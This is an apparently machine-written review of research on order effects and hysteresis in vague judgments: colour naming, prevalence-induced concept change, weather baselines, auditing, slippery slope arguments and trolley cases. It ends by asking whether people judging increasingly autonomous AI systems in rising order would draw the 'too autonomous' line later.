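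One experiment is limited support for Raffman's stronger claim, made in 2017, that vague words could not apply to continuously changing things without order effects. People easily apply "green" to shuffled patches, where there is no run of earlier patches for a new answer to spread back over. If the claim covers only people who go through a row in order, a counterexample would be a competent speaker who calls patch 7 green and then, when taken back to patch 6, calls it blue again. Even a few participants who reliably did this would show that speakers can use vague words without the effect.

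Raffman also uses the flips to argue that colours are not physical properties of objects. If colours are whatever our colour words name, a colour that changes with the order of judging must depend on us. An epistemicist can accept the experimental results but reject this conclusion, because on that view only the participant's answer changed. The flips are evidence against physical colours only if both answers are true, and theories of vagueness disagree about whether they are.

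### Changing one's mind without a series

People also change their verdicts on borderline cases when the items are not arranged in a series. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré asked sixty psychology students whether each of 132 items, most of them borderline cases, belonged to a category, such as whether chess is a sport. The students did the task again about a month later. Each student saw the items in a random order.

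The students changed 16 per cent of their answers for ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools) and 19 per cent for made-up ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. No student gave identical answers both times for more than one of the six categories. Only eight items got the same answer both times from everyone, and all eight were clear members, such as goldfish and hammers.

We would expect some of this from any S-shaped curve. If a person calls an item green with probability *p*, independently on each occasion, she changes her answer between two occasions with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For the invented participant with a boundary of 8 and an *s* of 1, that is 50 per cent at patch 8, 39 per cent at patch 7 and 21 per cent at patch 6. The average over all fifteen patches is about 13 per cent, so even with no order effect she would give about one patch in eight a different name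 in a second session. These figures are not strictly comparable with the students' results, since the students could also answer "unknown" and a change to or from "unknown" counted as inconsistent.

Verheyen and colleagues argue that more than a shifting threshold is involved. They fitted a statistical model that groups people by the criteria they seem to use. For example, one person may think of fish as a zoological kind and another as food. For 73 per cent of the students, the model assigned the two sessions to different groups in at least one category. The researchers concede that this probably overstates how common such changes are, because they chose categories on which people were already known to differ in this way. They also leave open whether it happens with perceptual categories like colours. When a row varies only from blue to green, people have few alternative criteria to switch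 between.

Égré's encyclopedia article *Vagueness* (2026) describes a model that helps to separate this kind of inconsistency from an order effect. In the model, "tall" means taller than a threshold that varies. If the threshold follows a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5, a man of 185 centimetres counts as tall about 84 per cent of the time. Égré thinks the best description of vague words combines an open meaning of this sort with imperfect knowledge of the thing we are judging.

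The same model applies to a forced march. If a person draws a new threshold for every patch, she will be inconsistent near the middle, but on average the direction will make no difference. If she draws one threshold at the start of a run and keeps it, her boundary will vary from run to run, but H will still average zero. She will never flip after a reversal, because the threshold has not moved. Neither kind of variation produces an order effect, so the students' changes of mind about chess are not evidence of one.

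## Does the boundary move when the mix of cases changes over time?

In a forced march, a person judges the items in strict order. Outside the laboratory, cases usually arrive in mixed order, and the frequency of each kind changes over time. A town with a warming climate still has cold weeks, but fewer of them. Experimenters can imitate this by showing items in random order while changing the proportion of each kind.

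### When clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, each for half a second, and asked whether each was blue. The 100 possible shades ranged from very purple to very blue. For half of the students, each dot was equally likely to come from the purple or the blue half of the range. For the others, the share from the blue half was 50 per cent over the first 200 dots, fell to 40, 28 and 16 per cent in successive blocks of 50, and stayed at 6 per cent from dot 351 to the end.

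Students with the steady mix answered the same way at the end as at the beginning. By the end, students who saw fewer and fewer blue dots called blue some shades in the middle of the row that they had earlier called not blue. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change. They published the curves and their statistical coefficients but did not express the shift as a number of shades, so it is hard to compare with the H values from colour naming.

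The same thing happened with faces. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether people shown in computer-generated images were a threat. The faces ranged in 60 small steps from unthreatening to threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to see more of the intermediate faces as threats.

In another study, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. The researchers had used scores from online raters to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, which tired colour vision can't explain.

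### Warnings, pay and sudden changes

Students drifted even when told that blue dots would become less common. The researchers told this to some of another 39 students to test whether the earlier students had drifted only because they had not realised that the mix was changing.

In a larger experiment with 91 students, the researchers asked some of those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots to give the same answer whenever a dot came up again. Others got the same request and were told that the five most consistent participants would receive a $10 bonus. The drift persisted in both groups. The coefficient that compares a group's drift with the steady group was 22 for students without instructions, 28 for those who had only the request, and 15 for those who could also win money. The differences between the three were statistically significant. The chance of a bonus reduced the drift by roughly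 30 per cent relative to students without instructions, while the request alone went with a larger drift.

The request was hard to obey because it meant remembering verdicts on a hundred similar shades. The students also had no reference dots. In the 2013 colour experiments, order had no detectable effect when both end colours stayed in view, so keeping reference dots in view might also stop the boundary from moving here.

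A further experiment with 37 students compared a gradual fall from 50 to 6 per cent with a sudden one. The two groups drifted by nearly the same amount (coefficients of 15.9 and 15.3). This is some evidence against the idea that people accept a change because each step is too small to notice. If that were the reason, a sudden fall should have had a different effect. The students' final standard seems to have depended on the mix in front of them, however it had come about.

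### Rank and range

In 2022, Levari proposed an explanation based on range-frequency theory, which says that people judge an item by both its position between the extremes and its rank among the items they have seen. When blue dots are rare, a bluish purple dot is bluer than almost everything a person has seen lately, so it seems bluer than it did when blue dots were common.

A small calculation gives the size of the effect. Write *x* for a shade's position on the row, from 0 to 1. If 6 per cent of the dots come from the blue half, a shade in the purple half ranks above a fraction 0.94 × 2*x*, or 1.88*x*, of the dots. With a weight *w* on the range, the boundary lies where the two parts add up to one half:

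$$wx+(1-w)\,1.88x=\tfrac12\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{0.5}{1.88-0.88w}$$

| Share of dots from the blue half | Boundary if range and rank count equally | Boundary if range counts for 80% | Boundary if range counts for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Shade 35 | Shade 43 | Shade 48 |
| 50% | Shade 50 | Shade 50 | Shade 50 |
| 94% | Shade 65 | Shade 57 | Shade 52 |

In the 2013 colour-naming results, the fitted weight on the range was about 95 per cent. Here that weight would move the boundary by only two shades in a hundred, which would barely show on a graph, but the 2018 curves are visibly offset. So rank probably counts for more when people judge hundreds of dots in jumbled order than when they go along an ordered row.

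The theory also implies that lengthening the blue end of the row as blue dots become rarer could stop the drift. A middling shade would then rise in rank but fall in its position within the range. At a weight of 80 per cent, lengthening the row by 28 per cent would cancel the drift exactly. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that Levari tried this kind of change and that it reduced or removed the effect.

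Albrecht and Spektor see it as a strength of the theory that the comparison happens automatically, because this would explain why instructions don't help. But the drift was smaller among students who could win money, which suggests that people have at least some control over it. Albrecht and Spektor also say it is unclear whether people's categories change in a lasting way or only while the surrounding items stay the same.

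### When clear cases become common

To learn about a rising series, we need the opposite experiment, in which clear cases become more frequent. Levari and colleagues ran one with only 22 students, and only with dots. Some of the students saw the share of blue dots rise from 6 per cent over the first 200 dots to 50 per cent from dot 351 onwards. By the end, these students were less likely to call the middle shades blue than they had been at the start.

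The students became stricter only compared with their own earlier answers, although the result looks like a late switch of the kind that tolerance would lead us to expect. On the 80 per cent version of the calculation, their boundary began at shade 43, because blue dots were so rare, and ended at shade 50, where it would have been all along for people with an even mix. The last row of the table suggests that someone who saw mostly blue dots would become stricter than someone with an even mix, but nobody in the 2018 study saw mostly blue dots.

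Comparison with recent items can move the boundary either way, depending on when the borderline item appears. In a strictly rising series, it makes people switch to "blue" earlier, because every previous shade was more purple. In a jumbled series, a borderline shade such as shade 45 appears repeatedly. Once blue dots are common, it often appears among bluer ones, and people are less likely to call it blue than they were before.

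When the mix of cases changes, experimenters can see how people judge an old borderline case after getting used to clearer ones. A march can't show this unless the experimenter reverses it, because nobody is asked about shade 45 again once the series has reached shade 80. If both effects hold outside the laboratory, people would apply a word rather early to the first borderline cases they meet, and later stop applying it to some of them.

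### Replications, and an effect in the opposite direction

All 342 participants in the seven 2018 studies were Harvard students, so it matters whether other people show the same drift. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes two experiments in which the boundary of "blue" moved again. Both range-frequency theory and a 1984 model of how people set their criterion for answering predicted the size and timing of the shift, so the result does not favour either.

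In a further task, participants compared colours for similarity without naming them. The similarities they perceived still depended on whether the mix was even or 90 per cent of the colours came from one category. This is evidence that the mix affects more than which word people choose.

The drift has also appeared in judgments of mental illness and body weight. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that as identifiable symptoms became rarer, people's idea of mental illness widened to include symptoms they had previously excluded, though the effects were small. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, describes a study by Sean Devine of McGill University and colleagues in which an abundance of thin bodies changed what women regarded as a normal weight.

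The evidence is less consistent for bodies than for dots. In *Report #11*, a review of Devine's paper for the project Transparent Replications, Svoboda and Metskas (2024) objected that the paper did not discuss what its non-significant results for two hypotheses meant for its overall claims. According to Albrecht and Spektor, the effect occurs when people judge women's bodies but not when they judge men's, which a simple rule about rank and range would not predict. In 2026, FORRT, a network for reproducible research, was still using its list entry *Prevalence-induced concept change* to call for collaborators to replicate the 2018 studies.

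People who search for rare targets usually err the other way. When few scans contain a tumour, observers become more reluctant to report one and miss a larger share. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated why people judging the blue dots had done the opposite, and found that the direction of the error can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 results from visual search, found that the reluctance increases with the difference in prevalence, and that feedback strengthens it.

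When people are corrected, they get more answers right by guessing the common category when in doubt. Albrecht and Spektor saw the same bias in a small neural network trained on correct labels. On a test where about one item in six belonged to the rarer category, it recognised nearly every common item but only 61 per cent of the rare ones. Borderline cases of a vague word normally have no answer key, and Levari and his colleagues note the same about their own questions. The drift without feedback is therefore the better guide to borderline cases.

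### Unusual weather over several years

The dot experiments cover at most 1,000 judgments in one sitting. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied a standard that moves over years. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent by users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many from each county mentioned the weather each week. They measured how far each county's temperatures had moved from its averages for the same weeks in 1981 to 1990.

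People wrote more about the weather when the temperature was unusual for the place and season. In counties that had recently warmed, they wrote less about warm weeks and more about cold ones. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 degrees Celsius below the old average drew extra comment at first, but not after a county had had such cold for more than five years in a row. Comment on hot, humid weeks seemed to fade even faster, although that estimate is less precise.

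From the cold weeks, the researchers estimated the baseline that people use. Temperatures from 2 to 8 years earlier make it up, and those from 2 to 4 years earlier count most:

$$B_y=\sum_{k=2}^{8}w_k\,T_{y-k}$$

Here $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature *k* years before year *y*, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. If the temperature rises by a steady amount *r* each year, the gap between this year and the baseline is *r* times the average age of the remembered years, however much warming has already taken place. In an invented county that warms by 0.05 degrees a year, where the remembered years are four years old on average, each year is 0.2 degrees above what people are used to. After 80 years the county is 4 degrees warmer, and the gap is still 0.2 degrees.

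Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. Temperatures rose far above those of 1981 to 2010 but stayed only slightly above the moving baseline, and in 26 per cent of years they were below it. A strict sorites series ends at a clear case, so everyone must change their answer at some point, but people whose baseline keeps up with the change may never have to.

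However, a moving standard can be correct. "Unusual" means out of line with what usually happens, so a summer that was unusual in 1985 may rightly count as usual in 2015. The same doesn't hold for "harmful". The researchers also looked for a fixed response by measuring how positive or negative people's other posts were. Extreme temperatures still made those posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather, so they had apparently got used to it without suffering less.

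What people write about the weather is also an imperfect guide to how they judge it, since someone may think a week very hot and not mention it because everybody already knows. The study compares counties with different histories rather than following particular people as they change their minds. The researchers add that storms, floods and other acute events may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

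Despite these limits, the study measures a standard that lasts from one year to the next and moves as experience accumulates, which no forced march has done. Raffman's participants changed their verdicts on a patch within seconds, and those changes don't show what they would have answered a month later. Some work on medical images covers timescales between seconds and years. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, reports that the effects of disease prevalence and feedback persist from one block of trials to another.

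### A sliding scale or two states

Displaying a gradual change differently may help people notice it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about Townsville, a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers matched the two sets of graphs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

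On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. The people who saw the freezing record also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, the published version of the work, reports a difference in impact ratings of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen viewer of the freezing record would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the temperatures about 61 per cent of the time. The difference held up in a repeat with 440 people, in a version that added a trend line to the temperatures (301 people), and with real lake and temperature data (247 people).

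Liu and colleagues think that a record with only two states creates an illusion of sudden change. In a separate experiment with 398 people, 73 per cent of those who saw freezing data thought the pattern had shifted at some point, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both with a constant rate of change and no jump. People who perceived a shift also rated the impact higher, but this alone does not prove that the illusion raised the ratings.

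The researchers also built a statistical model that estimates where a single jump is most likely to lie. Its estimates were more concentrated on particular years for freezing data than for temperatures. With temperatures, the model can treat a slow rise as ordinary scatter around two averages. A record of "froze" and "did not freeze" has no separate measure of scatter, so the model attributes the trend to a change in the odds of freezing. Because the model always assumes exactly one jump, it explains why people agree on a date better than it explains why they believe in a jump at all.

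An unfrozen lake may also upset people more than a warmer winter, because it means the end of skating, and Liu and colleagues discuss this greater emotional weight as another explanation. Everyone in these experiments saw the town's whole history at once, so their baselines could not drift over the eight decades. The results concern how people read a record of slow change, and they do not show that a two-state record would stop people from getting used to the change as they lived through it.

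Some slow changes can't be graphed this way. Whether a lake froze over in a given winter has a fairly clear answer. To make the same kind of graph for "hot" or "blue", someone would first have to choose the point where the word begins to apply, and the word's meaning doesn't determine that point.

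## Do judgments of conduct shift when cases get worse by small steps?

An accountant audits the same client every year. In one case, the books are clean for three years, and in the fourth the client breaks the law in a few places. In another, the client stretches the rules slightly in the second year and further in the third, then commits the same offences in the fourth. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, argue that the accountant is much more likely to sign the fourth set of accounts in the second case. That would be hysteresis in how the accountant applies the vague word "unacceptable".

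People expect reasons for verdicts on conduct but not for colour names. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, notes that choosing to use a word differently does not seem to settle a moral borderline case. An auditor owes an explanation if she passes accounts that she would have failed in another order, unlike a person who calls patch 6 blue going through the series and green on the way back.

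If she passes them, there are at least three possible causes. Her line between acceptable and unacceptable may have moved, so the accounts now look fine to her. She may still think they are bad but want to be consistent, because she passed nearly identical accounts last year. Or she may have changed her mind for a reason, such as learning that the stretched rules protect nobody. In all three cases an experimenter would record a late switch.

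### Auditors and a jar of pennies

Gino and Bazerman's experiments are the best-known test of the accountant's situation. Bazerman no longer stands by them, but their design still shows how hard it is to tell the three causes apart.

In the first study, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar that held about $10 in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, they saw someone's estimate of the amount. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 per cent. For half of the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh round. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

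The group with the gradual rise approved 52 per cent of the $14 estimates, and the group with the jump approved 24 per cent. Gino and Bazerman repeated the comparison three times, changing what people earned.

| Study | People | What approvers earned | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of each estimate they approved, with a risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
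| 2 | 74 | The same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half | 73 | The same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half | 75 | A fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

An approval in the first study is weak evidence of what the approver believed. She received 4 per cent of any estimate she approved, or 56 cents for an estimate of $14. The computer checked one time in ten and charged her $5 if the estimate was more than 10 per cent off, so approving such an estimate cost her 50 cents on average. She therefore lost nothing on average by signing a statement she knew to be false, and could gain up to six cents.

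The second study came closest to testing whether people's own view of the jar had changed. After twelve rounds of approving or rejecting estimates, participants made their own for four rounds and earned money for accuracy. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, and the other group's $10.23. The gradual rise therefore seems to have increased how much people thought was in the jar, but not by enough to explain their approvals. To sign honestly for $14, a person must believe that the jar holds at least $12.73. If the gradual group's estimates followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of $1.32, only about 11 per cent of the group would have believed that, yet the group approved 43 per cent of the $14 estimates.

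A wish to be consistent doesn't explain the approvals either. In the first study, 26 per cent of the gradual group approved the estimate in round 11 and 61 per cent approved an almost identical one in round 12. At least a third of the group must have rejected $14 and then accepted almost the same figure one round later. Gino and Bazerman suggest that participants may have been rewarding small violations or growing less sensitive to repeated ones.

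Even if we accept their results, the studies do not show where the boundary lies. The gradual estimates left the permitted 10 per cent range in round 4, but Gino and Bazerman counted approvals only from round 11, so their analysis does not show when people first objected. No group saw the estimates fall from $14 to $10, so H cannot be calculated. The participants were also judging accuracy as much as conduct. When 36 other people rated the same estimates, they considered the less accurate ones less ethical, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.43).

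Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper. It did not confirm the original result, and he said he had lost faith in the paper's claims. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report what they know about the data in their joint papers. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, belongs to a series that presents evidence of fraud in four of Gino's other papers. She has denied falsifying data.

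A small sample probably doesn't explain the failed replication. The first study found a difference of about 0.86 standard deviations, and a study with only 22 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. The effect probably won't appear in a preregistered repeat, where researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. At the very least, it must be much smaller than the first study reported.

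Research on people's own misconduct doesn't show where they would draw the line for others, because someone who cheats more and more may know throughout that it is wrong. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues argue in *The slippery slope* that small transgressions lead people to larger ones. But PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017) describes four studies of bribery that suggest a more abrupt pattern, with people readily taking a sudden chance to gain a lot.

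### Accepting one case and then the next

People who make slippery slope arguments say we should not allow harmless conduct because they predict that allowing it will lead us to allow terrible conduct. A familiar example is the argument that if abortion is permissible shortly after conception, it must also be permissible a day later, and so on until just before birth.

Treated purely as logic, the slippery slope argument is a sorites argument and fails for the same reasons. Asgeirsson points out that any workable answer to the paradox must reject tolerance, reject the argument's validity or accept an absurd conclusion, and that each of these also defeats the slippery slope argument. In his view, a respectable version must rest on evidence about what is likely to happen once people accept the first case.

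That makes it a question for psychologists. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued in 2007 that decision theory can separate good slippery slope arguments from bad ones. Let *A* be the harmless case and *C* the terrible one. On such an account, the argument against allowing *A* succeeds when

$$[P(C\mid A)-P(C\mid \text{not }A)]\times \text{cost}(C)>\text{benefit}(A)$$

Suppose allowing *A* brings a benefit of 1 and *C* would cause a harm of 20. If allowing *A* raises the chance of *C* from 2 to 10 per cent, it adds an expected harm of 1.6, which exceeds the benefit, so the argument is sound. If the chance rises only to 4 per cent, the added expected harm is 0.4 and the argument is unsound.

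Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, propose that accepting *A* makes *C* more likely by changing the category, a mechanism they call category boundary re-appraisal. Once people count cannabis as a legal drug, for example, "legal drug" covers a wider range of substances, and the next one is easier to admit. The paper's three experiments supported this mechanism. The more alike the first and last cases on a slope were, the more likely people were to think that both belonged in the same category.

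The invented judge from the colour examples shows that similarity matters so much because a single acceptance barely affects distant cases. She now judges fifteen acts, from harmless (1) to appalling (15), with a boundary of 8 and an *s* of 1, so she accepts act 9 about 27 per cent of the time. If accepting act 8 moves her boundary up by one step, her chance of accepting act 9 rises to 50 per cent. Her chance of accepting act 12 rises only from 2 to 5 per cent, and for act 15 it stays far below 1 per cent.

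If each acceptance moves her boundary by another step, she has an even chance of accepting each later act when she comes to it. To reach act 15 she must accept seven more acts in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 128. With a fixed boundary, it would be practically zero. Re-appraisal can therefore make the worst outcome more likely and still leave it unlikely, so whether the slope argument succeeds depends heavily on how bad that outcome is.

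This mechanism resembles hysteresis, since the range of accepted cases grows as people accept more of them. Baumgaertner's toy program works the same way, counting 60 as "middle-aged" once it has stored 55. But colour namers in the 2013 experiments did the opposite and switched early. One difference may be that one person's answer about a colour patch doesn't bind anyone else. In law, a ruling on one case is a reason to rule the same way on a similar case, so a judge who extends a category after a precedent may be making a reasoned update. The reason to follow precedent can be hard to resist. Asgeirsson describes Timothy Endicott's example of a set of identical defendants whom the law requires the state to prosecute "within a reasonable time". One day's delay makes no difference to what is reasonable, but somewhere in the middle a court has to try one defendant and release another who waited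 almost as long.

The tendency to put similar things in the same category is among the best-established findings in psychology, and this part of Corner and colleagues' result would very probably hold up in a preregistered replication. It is less certain that one person's verdicts on a series of acts become more lenient in this way. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, find only a few lines of empirical research on slippery slope thinking. They describe Corner and colleagues' work as showing which features of an argument lead people to endorse it, and someone can be persuaded by a slippery slope argument without their own judgments being likely to shift.

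### Two trolley cases in either order

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of scenarios affected moral philosophers and two other groups about equally. We would expect moral philosophers to be the least affected, because they have thought about the cases before and have general principles to apply. The scenarios concerned whether harm is worse as a means to an end than as a side effect (the doctrine of double effect), whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, and whether bad luck can make an act more blameworthy.

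The trolley problem is the standard pair of cases for the first question. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, he can stop it only by pushing a large man in front of it. People generally find the lever more acceptable than the push. Studies have typically found that people judge the lever more harshly just after condemning the push, but that approving of the lever first does little to soften their judgment of the push.

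This is assimilation, which resembles hysteresis in that an earlier verdict carries over to the next case. But the push and the lever do not form a sorites series, because they differ in an obvious way that many people think matters. The result does fit what happens in the middle of a row of colours, because the less settled verdict shifts more.

After judging the scenarios, the philosophers in the same study said whether they endorsed the related general principles, and their answers depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the scenarios. This makes it hard to defend them by saying that they learned something from the first case, for example that thinking about the push may have helped them notice that the lever also kills a person who would have lived.

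By then, everyone had the same cases to reason from. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, multiplies the odds on a claim by one factor for each piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }H,E_1)}$$

Taking $E_2$ first changes the individual factors but not their product, so a person who reasons perfectly ends with the same belief in either order. Halfway through, she may rationally differ from someone who began at the other end, because they have seen different evidence. Any difference that remains after both have seen all the evidence must have another cause.

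A wish to be consistent could produce this order effect. A philosopher who judges the push first condemns it, then condemns the lever to match, and sees no need for a principle that separates them. A colleague who judges the lever first approves of it, then condemns the push, and needs such a principle to defend both verdicts. Both positions are coherent, and each philosopher would have reached the other's if the cases had come in the opposite order. A shift in the standard of judgment could produce the same answers, and these data cannot rule it out.

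In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for conditions that might protect philosophers from order effects. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different variants of the scenario or other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the order effect, and philosophers were no less subject to it than other academics. They also found no smaller effect among people who knew the trolley problem, who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, or who claimed expertise on the issue.

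The order effect would probably appear again in a preregistered replication, since it appeared in two studies and in every group. The claim that expertise does not reduce the effect is somewhat weaker, because it rests on finding no difference between groups, and a modest advantage for experts is easy to miss. The studies do show that experts are not immune. Both papers concern moral puzzles that philosophers discuss but rarely have to act on, so they are weaker evidence about professionals who give verdicts every day and whose mistakes have consequences.

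### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found in *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) that people who judge one case after another tend to lean away from their previous verdict. Asylum judges in the United States were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Baseball umpires, who rule whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. Cameras had recorded where each pitch went, so the researchers could compare pitches in the same place. Loan officers reviewing applications in a field experiment in India showed the same pattern, most strongly when their pay depended least on accuracy.

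Umpires showed a larger lean when the pitch was close to the edge of the zone, as expected with borderline cases. The lean was small. On the invented judge's curve, a difference of 3.3 points at the boundary corresponds to about an eighth of a step, compared with half a step to one step in colour naming.

The direction matches enhanced contrast, since a strong asylum claim might make the next one look weak. Chen and his colleagues consider this possible but think another explanation fits better. People who expect chance to even itself out believe that after one deserving applicant the next is less likely to be deserving. The economist Matthew Rabin has modelled this mistake as drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If a judge thinks of her applicants as thirty balls, fifteen of them deserving, then after approving one she expects the next to be deserving with probability 14/29,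 or 48 per cent, and after rejecting one, 15/29, or 52 per cent. This difference of about 3.4 points can tip a case whose merits are evenly balanced, but not a clear one.

On this explanation, the judge mistakenly updates her expectations about the next applicant from the merits of the last, though the two are normally unrelated. Her standard has not moved, and she is not trying to match her last verdict. The evidence in two of the three settings comes from records of real decisions, and other researchers can check the finding on later years. This result is therefore the one in this area most likely to hold up in a preregistered replication, at least as a finding about successive rulings.

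Expecting verdicts to alternate makes sense only to someone who thinks that cases arrive in no particular order, so this expectation transfers poorly to conduct that gets worse by small steps. An auditor who can see that each year's accounts are slightly worse than the last has no reason to think a bad year is due.

Chen and his colleagues also found a stronger lean when successive cases shared similar characteristics, whereas Corner and colleagues found that similarity makes people more likely to put cases in the same category. The two findings rely on different kinds of similarity. Two asylum seekers from the same country have similar backgrounds, but one may have a much better claim than the other. Cases on a slippery slope are similar in the feature that decides the verdict. Acts that get worse by small steps are similar in this way too, which gives some reason to expect a late switch.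 But so are neighbouring colour patches, and people who named them one by one switched early.

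## Would judging ever more autonomous AI systems in rising order put "too autonomous" later?

When a developer lets each new AI product do slightly more without human approval, its customers and regulators are in much the same position as an auditor whose client bends the rules a little further every year. The claim is that people who judge such systems in rising order will first call one "too autonomous" at a higher level of autonomy than people who judge the same systems in random order. In the terms of the colour experiments, the ascending boundary would lie above the random-order boundary. A positive H would not be enough to establish this, because H does not take random order into account.

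Both groups must also have the same information. If the rising-order group learns along the way that the systems rarely fail, it has a reason other than the order of judging to draw the line higher.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this claim by October 2026. The nearest completed study, *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), had 24 people steer a robot arm along a path while the robot's controller did part of the steering. Half began with a robot that contributed little (0 or 20 per cent of the control) and moved on to one that contributed a lot (60 or 80 per cent), and the other half did the reverse. The order made no detectable difference to any measure, including trust and ratings of how autonomous the robot felt.

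With twelve people in each order, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.2 standard deviations or more. The researchers did not ask whether the robot was too autonomous. They also gave everyone labelled practice rounds with no autonomy and with medium autonomy, so people could compare later rounds with these. Colour matching, where both end colours stayed in view, showed no order effect either.

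*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the claim, but so far it is only a plan for an experiment. Romanian adults will imagine that they need facial surgery after an injury. They will read about software that analyses their scans, software that proposes options, software that simulates the result, and software that produces a plan the surgeon rarely changes. After each description, they will rate how acceptable the software is. The researchers will use four orders, one strictly rising and one strictly falling.

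Dina and colleagues predict that order will make no difference, and they will adjust for it if it does. Their data could still answer part of the question. A pilot will compare rising with falling order in two groups of 25, enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. If the full study reaches its target of 300 people, each order will have 75, enough to detect a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. But the study's four descriptions do not form a sorites series, because the steps between them are large. The descriptions also differ in what the software does, not only in how much the surgeon decides.

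### What the laboratory findings predict

If the last verdict tends to persist, as it did with ambiguous motion and with first runs of speech sounds, judging the systems in rising order would put "too autonomous" later. A person who has just accepted system 7 would accept system 8 more readily than she would have in random order. The proposal from research on slippery slope arguments that accepting one case widens the category leads to the same prediction.

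Results from colour naming predict the opposite, and the yes/no version of that task is closer to the question about AI. In it, people who started from "no" switched to "yes" roughly half a step before the middle of the row. Someone who calls the first few AI systems "not too autonomous" also starts from "no". If she drops that description as soon as it no longer strictly fits, she will call a system "too autonomous" sooner in rising order than in random order.

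On the range rule, the answer depends on when we ask. Suppose that systems 1 to *n* have come out so far, in even steps, and that a judge objects to any system in the top 30 per cent of the range. (With even steps, a system's rank gives the same number as its position in the range.) Her line is then at

$$L(n)=1+0.7\,(n-1)$$

When system 5 is the newest, her line is at 3.8, so she objects to systems 4 and 5. Once system 10 is out, the line is at 7.3, so she accepts systems 4 and 5 but objects to systems 8, 9 and 10. By system 15 the line is at 10.8, and she accepts system 10 as well. She objects to every new system when it appears and accepts it a few releases later.

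This rule assumes that her idea of the most autonomous possible machine changes as more autonomous systems come to market. If she already has a picture of a fully autonomous machine from films or novels, the top of her range is fixed and her line stays where it is. The experiments with blue dots suggest that the mix of cases matters too, since students called fewer in-between shades blue once clear blues became common. A moderately autonomous system would likewise seem less autonomous once most systems need no approval.

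Under backward spread, Raffman's proposal that a new verdict extends to the items just before it, a person who calls system 9 too autonomous would then say the same of systems 8 and 7, which she had accepted. If a regulator reasoned like this, objecting to one product would lead to doubts about two already in use. The range rule implies that old systems would come to seem acceptable again, but over a longer time. Both could hold, with a brief period of doubt about recent systems followed by a gradual return to accepting them.

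| What carries over | First "too autonomous" in rising order | Later verdicts on earlier systems |
|---|---|---|
| The last verdict persists, or the category widens | Later than in random order | They stay acceptable |
| People drop a description that no longer strictly fits | Earlier | No prediction |
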